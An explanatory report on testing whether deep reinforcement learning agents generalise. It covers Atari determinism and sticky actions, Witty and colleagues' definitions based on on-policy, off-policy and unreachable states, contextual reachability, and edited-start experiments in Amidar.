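# Measuring generalisation in deep reinforcement learning by varying start states and environment dynamics

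## Why is a high score in the training environment weak evidence of generalisation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the program learns using a neural network. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play video games and board games and control robots. Such a program generalises if it also does well in situations it did not meet in training. One family of tests checks this by changing the task after training, either by starting the program somewhere new or by altering how its surroundings respond to its actions. These tests are needed because a high score in a game does not always show that a program can play the game, since that depends on how it got the score.

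### States, policies and values

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which in a video game is everything in the console's memory, including the position of every character. The agent picks an action, such as a push of the joystick, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a reward, usually the change in the player's score. The dynamics, or transition function, T(s, a, s′), give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the start-state distribution and ends at a natural point, such as the loss of the player's last life.

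The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms train on a discounted return, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, although Atari researchers generally report the plain score. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation is over the start-state distribution, the dynamics and the policy's choices. A score is therefore an average over one set of start states and one set of dynamics, and states that the agent never visits contribute nothing to it.

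Many algorithms derive a policy from a value function. The action value q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Atari games have far too many states to store these values in a table, so Mnih and colleagues (2015) approximated them with a neural network, in an algorithm called deep Q-networks (DQN). The network receives the last few screen images and outputs a value estimate for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. After each step, the algorithm compares its old estimate q(s, a) with the target r + γ max q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate from the next state, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. It trains on a store of past steps and, for stability, computes the target with an older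 copy of the network. In a state the agent has never visited, the estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from the states the agent has visited.

### The missing test set

Image classifiers are tested on photographs held out from training, but reinforcement learning developed without this practice. Kirk and colleagues observed that much research still used benchmarks that evaluate a policy in exactly the same environment it was trained in. The usual measure of overfitting, the training score minus the test score, is then zero by definition, regardless of what the policy has learned.

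Testing the agent on withheld training data is not enough either. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the training data depend on the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent finds early on that one corner of a maze gives high reward and stays there. Nearly all its recorded steps will come from that corner, as will nearly all of any random tenth withheld for testing. Good performance on the withheld steps would show that the network uses the data it has well, but would not reveal that the agent failed to explore the rest of the maze. This matters because an agent in a large environment will probably meet unfamiliar states in use. Witty and colleagues call good performance on the states that the agent reaches from its usual starts "repetition", and rank it as the weakest kind of generalisation. They sort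 other states by whether the agent, or any agent, could reach them.

A high score can also come from the designer fitting the algorithm to the training environment. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues use the term evaluation overfitting for any case in which an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not across the range of conditions the evaluation was meant to represent. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a small textbook problem with a well-known optimal policy. An "algorithm" that contains this policy from the outset and learns nothing will beat every algorithm that learns. Honest researchers gradually do something similar, because a simulator lets them try any number of learning rates and state representations, and they learn more from each trial about the environment in which the algorithm will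 be scored. Whiteson and colleagues call the result environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself has become too specialised, and not only the policy it produces.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a platform that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games, became the field's standard benchmark, and its researchers had a partial answer to this problem from the beginning. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) proposed that researchers tune an algorithm on a few training games and then run it, ideally once, on games that were not used for tuning. This limits how closely designers can fit an algorithm to the test games, but it does little to show whether a policy has overfitted, because the agent still learns each test game from scratch and is scored in that same game. Not all researchers kept to the proposal, and by 2018 some were tuning on the whole suite or separately for each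 game.

Testing an agent on fresh episodes guards against overfitting only if those episodes differ from the old ones. Whiteson and colleagues were too optimistic, at least about Atari, when they held that overfitting to particular data is typically not a concern in reinforcement learning because an evaluator can always generate fresh episodes from the simulator.

### Winning by rote

In the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), each game begins in the same state, and a given state and joystick input always lead to the same next state. A fixed sequence of actions therefore produces the same episode every time, so an agent can score well by finding a good sequence and replaying it while ignoring the screen. This is called open-loop control, whereas in closed-loop control the action depends on what the agent currently observes.

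The games varied between attempts when people played them. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the console had no source of randomness, so programmers used a number generator with a fixed seed and advanced it once per frame, including on the title screen. People start playing at unpredictable moments, so the generator's value is unpredictable when play begins. A program that always starts on the same frame removes those games' only source of chance.

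In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) show how well an agent can play by rote, using the Brute, an algorithm some of them had built to exploit determinism. The Brute treats the history of every action and observation in the episode so far as its state, and stores all the histories it has tried as a tree. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once at a node shows exactly what follows, and the algorithm can work backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total score available from each node. It then replays the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Two histories that differ in a single detail are separate nodes, and nothing learned at one carries over to the other, so the Brute cannot generalise.

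It nevertheless scored about twice as high as DQN in two of the five games in which Machado and colleagues compared them. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The "sticky" columns show scores from a noisy version of the games, explained later.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
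|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute made almost no progress in Freeway, so memorising does not work in every game. However, Machado and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method at the time in 45 of 55 games. Someone who saw only the deterministic scores for Asterix and Space Invaders would have picked the Brute as the more capable player.

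### No-ops, human starts and sticky actions

Researchers responded by adding randomness to the games, most simply by varying the start. Mnih and colleagues (2015) began each test episode with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing. The enemies keep moving during these steps, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer matches their positions. After the last no-op, the agent has full control and the game is as deterministic as before.

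Hausknecht and Stone tried this, with 0 to 499 no-ops, on an agent they knew to be a memoriser, a neural network they had evolved, by a process modelled on natural selection, on the fully deterministic games. Its score changed in all 61 games except Pitfall, where it had already scored zero. They also tested a second network, evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action on each frame. Its score also fell a good deal under random no-ops, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded that the method may be too harsh. Another possible explanation is that training with occasional random actions does not prepare an agent for an unfamiliar start.

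Machado and colleagues list several weaknesses of no-ops as a safeguard. No-ops have no effect in Freeway. In other games they produce at most one start state for each permitted number of no-ops, so a method like the Brute can still perform well by learning a separate action sequence for each. Hausknecht and Stone's memoriser could not do this because it evolved without no-ops and encountered them only in the test. No-ops are a much weaker check when the agent can train with them.

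Human starts vary the initial state more widely. The tester records states while a person plays and begins each test episode from one of them, as Nair and colleagues (2015) did. The agent may then start in a situation quite unlike its usual opening, but the environment's dynamics are the same as in training and still deterministic.

Introducing chance throughout the episode requires interfering with the agent's actions. Hausknecht and Stone found that replacing the agent's choice with a random action on as few as 0.5% of frames derailed the memoriser. But a random action can also ruin a sound policy. In Q*bert, for example, one wrong hop may send the character off the edge of the pyramid. Repeating the agent's last action for an extra frame, instead of inserting a random one, did the most damage to the memoriser and the least to the network that had evolved with noise.

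Machado and colleagues turned that idea into a standard called sticky actions. At every time step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability ς, which they set to 0.25, and executes the previous action again. An agent that keeps requesting the new action gets it after k extra repeats with probability ς^k(1 − ς), so long delays are rare, but short ones are enough to defeat rote play. If a memorised sequence switches action ten times, the chance that all ten switches happen on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move, and in Q*bert it can stop pressing before it reaches the edge. Sticky actions leave the start of the game and the emulator's code unchanged, but they change the dynamics the agent faces, because the same choice in the same position no longer has one certain result.

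The table shows that with sticky actions the Brute lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11% and rose slightly in two games. An older learning method with hand-designed features, which Machado and colleagues also ran, lost up to a fifth of its score. Every agent in the sticky columns had also trained with sticky actions, so the experiment does not fully support their claim that sticky actions allow a test of an agent's robustness to perturbation. The results show that DQN can learn without relying on determinism. They don't show whether a DQN policy trained in the deterministic game would still score well once noise was added, which is what Hausknecht and Stone tested with their memoriser.

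Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and evaluation, so a high score under their protocol is still a score in the training environment, from the one usual start. It is good evidence that the agent responds to what is on the screen, but the noise only takes the agent to states near the paths its own policy follows from that start.

### What a tester can change

Whiteson and colleagues proposed a more general solution, which is to score agents on many environments drawn from a stated distribution. In one of their examples, the agent must hover a helicopter in wind whose velocity is unknown and varies between trials. The designer may know the distribution and tune the agent to it, but cannot know which wind velocities will be used in the test. By stating the distribution, the evaluator also specifies the range of conditions the agent should handle, so failure outside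 that range does not count as overfitting in their terms.

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) classifies work on generalisation by the part of the decision problem that is modified. According to the survey, a modification used in training can serve equally well to test a finished policy. Three parts can be varied without changing the task, as defined by the rewards.

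A tester can change the start state, so that the agent faces an unfamiliar situation while the rules stay the same. Changing the dynamics makes the same action in the same situation have different results, as when a car meets a slippery road. A tester can also change the observation, which is the image or sensor reading through which the agent perceives the state. New colours or a new camera angle change what the agent receives without changing the effects of its actions. Changes to the start and the observation overlap somewhat, because a new start usually gives the agent new images too.

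Researchers have paid less attention to changes in the dynamics than to changes in the start state or the observation. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued as suitable for testing generalisation, 42 could vary the start state, 29 the observation and only 19 the dynamics. Just one varied the dynamics alone. They attribute this largely to engineering, since rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Changes to the observation already have a large literature, so this report covers changes to the start state and the dynamics.

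## Which states should a trained agent be tested on?

A large environment has too many states to test an agent in all of them, so the meaning of a good result depends on which states are tested. An agent may do well in a state because it practised there or because it applies something it learned elsewhere. Witty and colleagues therefore group states by how an agent could have ended up in them, and set a separate standard for each group.

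### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Whether a state is on-policy, off-policy or unreachable depends on the trained agent's policy π, the usual start states and a small probability α. A state is on-policy if the agent encounters it with probability greater than α when it follows π from a usual start. A state is reachable if at least one policy encounters it with probability greater than α. Off-policy states are reachable but not on-policy, and all remaining states are unreachable.

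An unreachable state must still belong to the environment, meaning that the transition function defines what happens next. In an Atari game, an arrangement of characters that never arises in play qualifies if the game can continue from it. Witty and colleagues would not expect any agent to cope with a screen of random dots, which does not qualify.

A grid simpler than the one they use illustrates the division. It has 5 rows and 6 columns, and every episode begins in the middle of the first column. At each step the agent must move one column to the right, either straight ahead or diagonally up or down. A diagonal move that would leave the grid becomes a straight one. The episode ends when the agent reaches the last column, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it lands on the middle square. Suppose the trained policy always goes straight.

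| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unreachable | unreachable | off | off | off | off |
| Row 2 | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off |
| Row 3 | on (start) | on | on | on | on | on (goal) |
| Row 4 | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off |
| Row 5 | unreachable | unreachable | off | off | off | off |

The 6 squares of the middle row are on-policy. The agent can reach any of three squares in column 2 with one move, and any square in column 3 with two. This makes 1 + 3 + (4 × 5) = 24 squares reachable, of which 18 are off-policy. No policy can reach the other 6, because the agent never moves left. They are still sensible starting squares, since the agent can reach the goal from all of them.

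A square's label depends on the training set-up. If training episodes could begin anywhere in the first column, all 30 squares would be reachable.

### Three definitions and two measures

For each group, Witty and colleagues compare three quantities. The first is v_π(s), the return the agent can actually expect from state s under its own policy. The agent's estimate of that return is v̂(s), and v*(s) is the return that the best possible policy would get. The threshold δ limits the error in the estimate, while β limits how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. Both are small positive numbers. The definitions are:

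- Repetition: δ > |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| and β > v*(s) − v_π(s), for every on-policy state s.
- Interpolation: δ > |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| and β > q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a), for every off-policy state s and every action a.
- Extrapolation: the same inequalities as for interpolation, for every unreachable state s and every action a.

Repetition uses the value of a state, so it concerns only the action the agent would choose there. Interpolation and extrapolation are more demanding because they use action values. The agent must also correctly judge the actions it would not choose, and must play well after taking any of them.

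An agent can meet one condition and fail the other. From the top square of column 5, no policy can reach the goal, because one move remains and the goal is two rows away. The best possible return is 0, so every agent meets the β condition there, but one whose network predicts a return of 0.9 fails the δ condition. An agent that never reaches the goal from a state where it could, and correctly predicts this, meets the δ condition but fails the β condition.

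In experiments, Witty and colleagues replace the two inequalities with two measures. Total accumulated reward (TAR) is the expected sum of undiscounted rewards that the agent collects starting from s. Value estimate error (VEE) is v̂(s) − v_π(s), so a positive VEE means that the agent overestimates the value of s.

TAR measures how well the agent plays, but it also depends on how much reward the state offers. At the top of column 5, every agent's TAR is 0, yet VEE still separates an agent that expects 0 from one that expects 0.9. This is why Witty and colleagues call VEE the more consistent measure. However, VEE can only be computed for agents that make value estimates. It is also signed, so overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others when a tester averages it. The definitions avoid this by using the absolute error.

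### Why a lookup table can pass

Suppose the agent in the grid stores its action values in a table instead of a network, with one entry for each square and move, all zero before training. If the agent moves at random during training, it lands on each off-policy square in at least one episode in nine on average, so the table soon holds accurate values for all 24 reachable squares. The agent then meets the definitions of repetition and interpolation, however small δ and β are. Yet nothing it learned about one square has affected its behaviour on any other. Witty and colleagues argue that most observers would not say this agent generalises, and that only their definition of extrapolation matches that judgement.

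The table entries for the 6 unreachable squares are still zero after training. If a tester starts the agent in the top left corner, it predicts a return of 0 and has no basis for choosing between moves. It still collects the reward, because two arbitrary moves bring it to column 3, where the table is accurate and the goal is still within range. The agent fails the extrapolation test only because it predicted 0 and received 1, and a tester who looked at TAR alone would have passed it. The reward would reveal the problem only if the agent faced a choice that affects its reward before it got back to familiar squares. A pit at the top of column 2 would be enough, because the table has no information for steering around it.

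In a real game, unlike this grid, an agent visits only a small fraction of the reachable states. A network that plays well from an off-policy state it has never seen has generalised. Kirk and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally used "generalisation" to mean coping with new states in the same environment.

An evaluator often cannot tell whether an agent has already seen a given state. An agent's policy changes throughout training, and DQN begins with mostly random moves, so the agent may have often visited a state in its first hours of training that it never visits once trained. Training records could show whether it did, but companies that sell trained agents may not share them. If a state is unreachable, the evaluator doesn't need records, because the agent could not have reached it under any policy. This is a stronger reason to test on unreachable states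 than the lookup table argument, since nobody would use a lookup table for an Atari game.

### Applying the definitions

When the environment is random, the boundary between on-policy and off-policy states depends on the choice of α. Suppose that each move in the grid goes where the agent intends with probability 0.9, and in each of the other two directions with probability 0.05. The agent still chooses to go straight every time, but it sometimes drifts. With the same agent and grid, 20 squares are on-policy and 4 are off-policy if α is 0.01, but all 24 reachable squares are on-policy if α is 0.001, which leaves no off-policy squares to test.

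In a long game with many random events, each state may be so unlikely that its probability does not exceed α. In robotics, where positions vary continuously, the probability of any exact position is usually zero. The division therefore works best in deterministic games with a fixed start, such as the one Witty and colleagues studied. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, define reachability similarly but require only a non-zero probability. For continuous environments, they count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions brings the agent arbitrarily close to it.

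The definitions also apply to every state in a group, but a tester can only sample those states. A sample can show that an agent fails to meet a definition, but not that it meets one, except in very small environments.

The β condition is also hard to check because it refers to the best possible return, which is rarely known. Weltevrede and colleagues could calculate it for Four Rooms, a small maze, by listing every state, but nobody can do that for a typical Atari game. Witty and colleagues point out that the best possible return from a given state is the same for all agents, so if two agents start there, the one with the higher TAR is closer to it. This comparison ranks the agents but does not show whether either is good.

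Another agent's success can help identify suitable test states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) proposes testing agents on controllable states. A state is controllable if it occurs in some high-return episode with at least as many steps remaining as the test will last. The requirement on remaining steps excludes the moments just before a robot falls over, even if the episode had already earned a high return.

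Lan and colleagues restrict the test to controllable states because a robot in a randomly chosen state may be unable to recover whatever the agent does, and its fall would then not be evidence of the agent's ability. To find controllable states, they run other well-trained agents and take states from the middle of those agents' best episodes.

If another agent collected 1,000 points after passing through a state in a deterministic environment, the best possible return from that state is at least 1,000. A test agent that collects 200 points from the same state falls short by at least 800, so it fails the β condition for any small β, even if the exact optimum is unknown.

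Whether a state is controllable is separate from whether the test agent has visited it. The top square of column 5 in the grid is reachable but not controllable, because no episode that passes through it reaches the goal. A square in the middle row is both controllable and on-policy. The top left corner fits Lan and colleagues' informal description of a controllable state, which is one from which at least one policy can succeed, but their formal definition excludes it because no episode from the usual start passes through it.

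### Contexts

All the tests so far keep the rules of the environment the same. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process to describe tests in which the rules may change. Each state has two parts, an underlying state s′ and a context c. The environment draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the start state, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent observes. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context itself.

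Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is a typical example. The context is the seed, the number from which the program generates a level. An agent usually trains on 200 levels and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range of seeds. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer, where "zero-shot" means the agent does no further training in the test contexts.

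*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of reachability to contexts that affect only the start state. A context is reachable if some policy could have encountered its start state during training. In one example, the agent moves across a grid with a coloured background. A test context with a different starting square but a familiar background is reachable, because the agent could have walked to that square in training. If the background is a new colour, the context is unreachable, because no action changes the colour.

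A new start can therefore still be reachable. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, each random seed produces a different starting posture. Weltevrede and colleagues list only six of its environments, including Reacher and Finger Turn, in which a new seed can produce an unreachable context. In these six, the seed also places a target that the agent cannot move. In the other environments, the robot could get from any start to any other.

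Weltevrede and colleagues also agree with Witty and colleagues about lookup tables. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state will be optimal in every reachable context, but they question whether to call this "generalization", since a table could achieve it by memorising.

### When a new context is a new start state

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Weltevrede and colleagues extend reachability to contexts that change the dynamics or the rewards. They do this by showing that, under one condition, any such context amounts to a change of start state.

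The condition is that the agent's observation and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of what happens next, so that R(s, a) = R(φ(s), a) and T(s, a) = T(φ(s), a), where φ(s) is what the agent observes in state s. The agent need not see the whole context, but every part that affects the rewards or the dynamics must be visible in every observation, including the first. Since the context stays the same throughout the episode, the first observation determines which rewards and dynamics apply.

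One can therefore treat the observations as the states ŝ of a single larger process with one transition function. In this process, the context only affects the probability of starting in each state ŝ₀:

p̂(ŝ₀) = Σ p(c) p̂(ŝ₀ | c), summed over the contexts c.

Four Rooms meets the condition. The agent must reach a goal that may be in another room, and the context sets the agent's starting position and direction, the goal and the doorways between rooms. The agent sees an image of the whole maze. Moving a doorway appears to change the dynamics, because a step that used to end at a wall now takes the agent into the next room. In the larger process, the agent has started in a different image, but the dynamics stay the same because walls block movement and doorways allow it in every image. The new context is reachable only if at least one training context had the same doorways and goal.

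Suppose that moves on the earlier grid never slip on a white floor but sometimes slip on an icy blue one. The larger process has 60 states, one for each combination of square and colour. An agent that always goes straight and has trained only on white still has 6 on-policy and 18 off-policy states, but it now has 36 unreachable ones, the 6 from before and all 30 blue squares. If the icy floor is white too, the condition fails. The same move from the same observation then has different outcome probabilities in different episodes, so no choice of starting observation can represent the ice.

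A tester with access to the simulator can still include the hidden ice in the full state, as the contextual formalism does, so every change of dynamics is formally a change of start state. But the agent cannot observe the ice and has no way of knowing about it on the first step. If its policy has a memory, it may be able to infer the ice later from the results of its moves. Weltevrede and colleagues do not formalise their result for agents that must rely on memory in this way.

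Witty and colleagues appear to disagree with this approach, because they say changes to the transition function are better described as transfer learning. They reason that new dynamics change the optimal action values q*, so the agent's learned actions may be wrong even in states it knows well. When only the start state changes, the agent can return to familiar states and use its policy there, as the agent with the table did in column 3.

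The doorways in Four Rooms never move during an episode, so an agent that starts in an unreachable context stays in unreachable states until the end. Weltevrede and colleagues exclude environments in which an agent could get back to reachable states. Their unreachable contexts therefore test the agent on unreachable states throughout the episode, whereas an unreachable start in a familiar setting may do so for only a few steps.

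In practice, though, both groups separate new states from transfer learning in nearly the same way. Witty and colleagues studied Amidar, a game in which the player moves along a network of tracks and avoids enemies. They count an extra piece of track as a new state, although it changes where the player can go, and they count a new rule for the enemies' movements as transfer learning. The agent can see the extra track on the screen from the start, but it could discover the enemies' new rule only by watching them move.

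It makes sense, then, to call a test a change of start state when the first observation reveals every relevant change, such as a moved doorway or a heavier load on a robot that can sense the load's weight. "Change of dynamics" is clearer when the change is hidden, such as a heavier pendulum given to an agent that observes only the pendulum's angle and speed. "Transfer learning" is a misleading name for a test of an unaltered policy because, as Kirk and colleagues note, research under that name generally allows some extra training in the new environment. The term does fit Witty and colleagues' test with the new enemy rule, because they retrained part of the network for 25 million steps before scoring it.

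### Two meanings of interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers who vary physical parameters often use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in another sense. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) call a test interpolation if its parameters are similar to those in training, and extrapolation if they are different. One of their environments is a pendulum with a standard length of 1. If an agent trains on lengths from 0.75 to 1.25, a test within that range is interpolation, and a test on lengths from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5 is extrapolation. If the agent trains only on the standard length, even a test between 0.75 and 1.25 counts as extrapolation.

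Witty and colleagues define interpolation and extrapolation differently from Packer and colleagues, so the same test can get opposite labels. Suppose an agent is tested on a maze with new doorways, made by the same generator as its training mazes. For Witty and colleagues, this is extrapolation if the maze is treated like the extra track in Amidar, because no action could have produced it in training. For Packer and colleagues, it is interpolation by analogy with the pendulum, because the maze is similar to the training mazes.

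| Test | Witty and colleagues | Packer and colleagues | Weltevrede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, from a square that the agent could reach but does not | Interpolation | No change of environment | Reachable |
| New doorways, from the generator that made the training mazes | Extrapolation | Interpolation, by analogy | Unreachable |
| Pendulum longer than any in training, with its length hidden from the agent | Transfer learning | Extrapolation | Outside the formal result |

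Packer and colleagues use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in close to their everyday sense, in which extrapolation goes further from the known cases. Witty and colleagues define the terms without regard to distance. In the grid, the square directly above the one where every episode begins belongs to the extrapolation test. The bottom right corner belongs to the interpolation test, although the trained agent never comes within a row of it.

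## What happened when the start of a learned Atari game was changed?

Witty and colleagues tested their definitions on Amidar, a game in which the player moves along a grid of 88 track segments while five enemies patrol the same tracks. The player scores the first time it covers a segment, which then appears filled in on the screen. The episode ends when an enemy touches the player. Every game starts in the same state, and the enemies follow the same routes at the same times whatever the player does, so only the player's moves can make one game differ from another.

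The agent was a version of DQN with three refinements. It estimated the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action (a dueling network), used a correction that reduces overestimates (double Q-learning), and learned more often from the past steps it had predicted worst (prioritised replay). Its input was the current screen and the three before it, in greyscale, and it chose among five movement actions. It received a reward of 1 whenever the score rose by any amount. Its reward in the ordinary game stopped improving after about 50 million training actions.

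Witty and colleagues then started the trained agent in an otherwise identical game with one segment already filled. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, yet the agent collected only about a tenth of its usual reward.

An agent that ignored the screen and replayed its moves from an ordinary game would have done much better. A filled segment is as easy to walk along as an empty one and doesn't affect the enemies' movements, so the episode would have been almost the same, minus the reward for one segment. The agent was therefore responding to the screen, unlike the Brute, which replayed a memorised sequence, and one unfamiliar detail was enough to spoil its choices. Nearly all the usual reward was still available from the edited start, so the agent fell far short of the best possible return.

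### Editing one thing at a time

The Arcade Learning Environment gives researchers a game's screen and the raw contents of its memory, but no guide to which part of the memory holds, for example, an enemy's position. Witty and colleagues therefore wrote Intervenidar, a close imitation of the game Amidar. A tester can choose which segments are filled, add new track, place the player or an enemy anywhere on the board, and change the enemies' movement rule without editing the source code.

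These features are latent variables, meaning that the agent sees only the pixels they produce. Editing one changes the state of the game, whereas the adversarial attacks that researchers had already used against neural networks alter only the image. Witty and colleagues also drew the details of each edit at random rather than searching for edits that would hurt the agent. A deliberate search might well have found worse failures.

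The main advantage of Intervenidar is that it helps a tester isolate the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent takes over from a person 500 steps into a game and soon dies. The player character's position and the pattern of filled segments probably both differ from what the agent would have reached by then. Either difference could have caused the failure, and the tester cannot tell which did. In Intervenidar, the tester can change one at a time, by filling a few segments without moving the player character or by moving it without changing the segments.

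Off-policy states are still useful because they can arise in play, and Witty and colleagues tested their agents on both kinds. They took off-policy states from three sources, every 100 steps from step 100 to step 900.

For human starts, four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues randomly selected 75 sequences of play that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took nine states from each, for a total of 675. Because of the minimum length, every state came at least 100 steps before the game ended, so death was not already unavoidable in any of them.

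In an agent swap, the agent being tested took over partway through a game that another trained agent had begun. Witty and colleagues used five agents to begin the games: the baseline, one trained with random opening moves, and three with smaller networks. They chose these five because they expected them to play differently enough to produce varied states. When one of the five was being tested, the other four provided the states.

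The remaining source of new states needed no other player. The agent played normally up to the chosen point, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed its policy. Witty and colleagues call this method k off-policy actions, where k is the number of random actions. They warn that testers should check whether such methods produce states the agent would not have reached, which can be hard to measure.

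To make unreachable states, they edited the board before play began, in five ways.

| Edit | What Witty and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Enemies removed | Between one and four of the five enemies, chosen at random |
| Enemy shifted | One random enemy, by 1 to 20 steps along its path |
| Segment added | One new vertical segment in a random place |
| Segments filled | Between one and four segments, none next to another |
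| Player moved | The player's starting tile, with at least one tile between the player and any enemy |

In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter workshop paper on the same experiments, Witty, Lee and colleagues explain that the agent cannot have met these states in training because the game is deterministic. For example, a game never starts with a filled segment, and the enemies have moved by the time the player fills one.

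### Standing still

Filling segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. From these starts the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any segments. Yet the edits were small. Filling four segments removes less than 5% of the 88 the player can score from, and agents that Witty and colleagues trained specifically on the two edits earned 77% and 90% of the baseline agent's usual reward.

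Moving the player was surprisingly harmful, given that the tracks, enemies and rules were unchanged from training and the agent had walked over much of the board in ordinary games. It had learned what to do at a given place when it arrived there at the usual time, with the usual segments already filled. An agent that stands still does not get back to a familiar tile, and one that does get back is in a familiar state only if the enemies and filled segments also match what it saw in training.

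Off-policy states seem to have harmed performance less than the edits did. Witty and colleagues report that episodes from the edited starts were consistently shorter and that the agent's value estimates were less accurate, although it overestimated its return in both groups. The comparison of lengths is not entirely fair, because the plotted off-policy episodes include the 100 to 900 steps before the test began, which the player had to survive for the test to take place.

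Removing enemies makes the board safer, and the moves from an ordinary game would still work, so a drop in reward after this edit is evidence of a fragile policy. Shifting an enemy may block a route that used to be safe, so the agent has to notice it and change course. A drop in reward after this edit could therefore partly reflect a more dangerous game.

### Longer training, smaller networks and random openings

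Witty and colleagues next tried to make the agent less fragile by adapting three standard remedies for overfitting from other kinds of machine learning: more training data, smaller models and more varied data.

Witty and colleagues saved copies of the baseline agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. Longer training raised the agent's reward from the usual start, as expected, but the copies with less training did slightly better in the unfamiliar states. They conclude that training until the reward stops rising may not be the best way to produce an agent that generalises, though they describe the gain from stopping early as minimal. Its cause is also hard to identify, because a longer run gives the agent a different mix of states as well as more of them.

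They reduced the size of the network in three ways. A DQN network begins with convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the image, and ends with fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into a value for each action. One agent had fully connected layers half the usual size, another had half as many pattern detectors in each of its three convolutional layers, and a third had its last convolutional layer removed. Halving the fully connected layers helped most across the edits. Removing a convolutional layer also helped, particularly when the edit involved enemies. Research on image recognition, by contrast, had suggested that deeper networks generalise better because they build more abstract features.

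The most effective change was to make the openings of training games more varied. Two agents began every training episode with random actions, 30 for one and 50 for the other, before following their own policies. The agent with 50 random actions outperformed the baseline agent in every condition, and earned almost twice the baseline's reward from human starts and from all five kinds of edited start. With a shifted enemy, it performed almost as well as an agent trained only on such games.

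This counts as better extrapolation in Witty and colleagues' sense. Random moves can take the player to new places, but they cannot add a track or remove an enemy, so the edited starts were just as unreachable for this agent as for the baseline. The improvement began from a low level, though. If an edit had cut the baseline agent's reward to a tenth of normal, doubling that reward would still give only a fifth of normal.

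The smaller differences between variants are less reliable. Witty and colleagues describe one agent of each type, and two agents with the same design can perform very differently when trained from different random seeds. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of each of their agents on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and one copy averaged less than 2 points in every trial. A near doubling across six test conditions is unlikely to come from chance variation in the measurements, but one lucky training run could still explain it. The slight advantage of stopping early could easily disappear with new seeds.

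### Retraining for new enemies

An agent could fail on the edited boards because its network had not learned to recognise tracks and enemies, or because it recognised them but used that information incorrectly. Witty and colleagues gave each agent a new task to try to find out what its convolutional layers had learned.

They replaced the enemies' timetable with a rule that depended on the track around each enemy. They then froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected layers for 25 million steps with the new enemies. If the frozen layers were detecting useful features, the rest of the network should have been able to learn a good policy from those features.

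The agents with random openings had performed best on the edited boards, but they did not have a comparable advantage after retraining. Witty and colleagues point out that this contradicts findings from image recognition, where networks that generalise better also tend to have features that transfer better to new tasks.

One possible explanation is that random openings mainly improved the fully connected layers, which the retraining then overwrote. This would fit with the finding that halving those layers helped more than either reduction in the convolutional ones. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Witty and colleagues did not try freezing the fully connected layers and retraining the convolutional ones. The retrained agents also had to learn a policy for a different game, and some of the differences between them may come from how well they learned it.

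### How far the results apply

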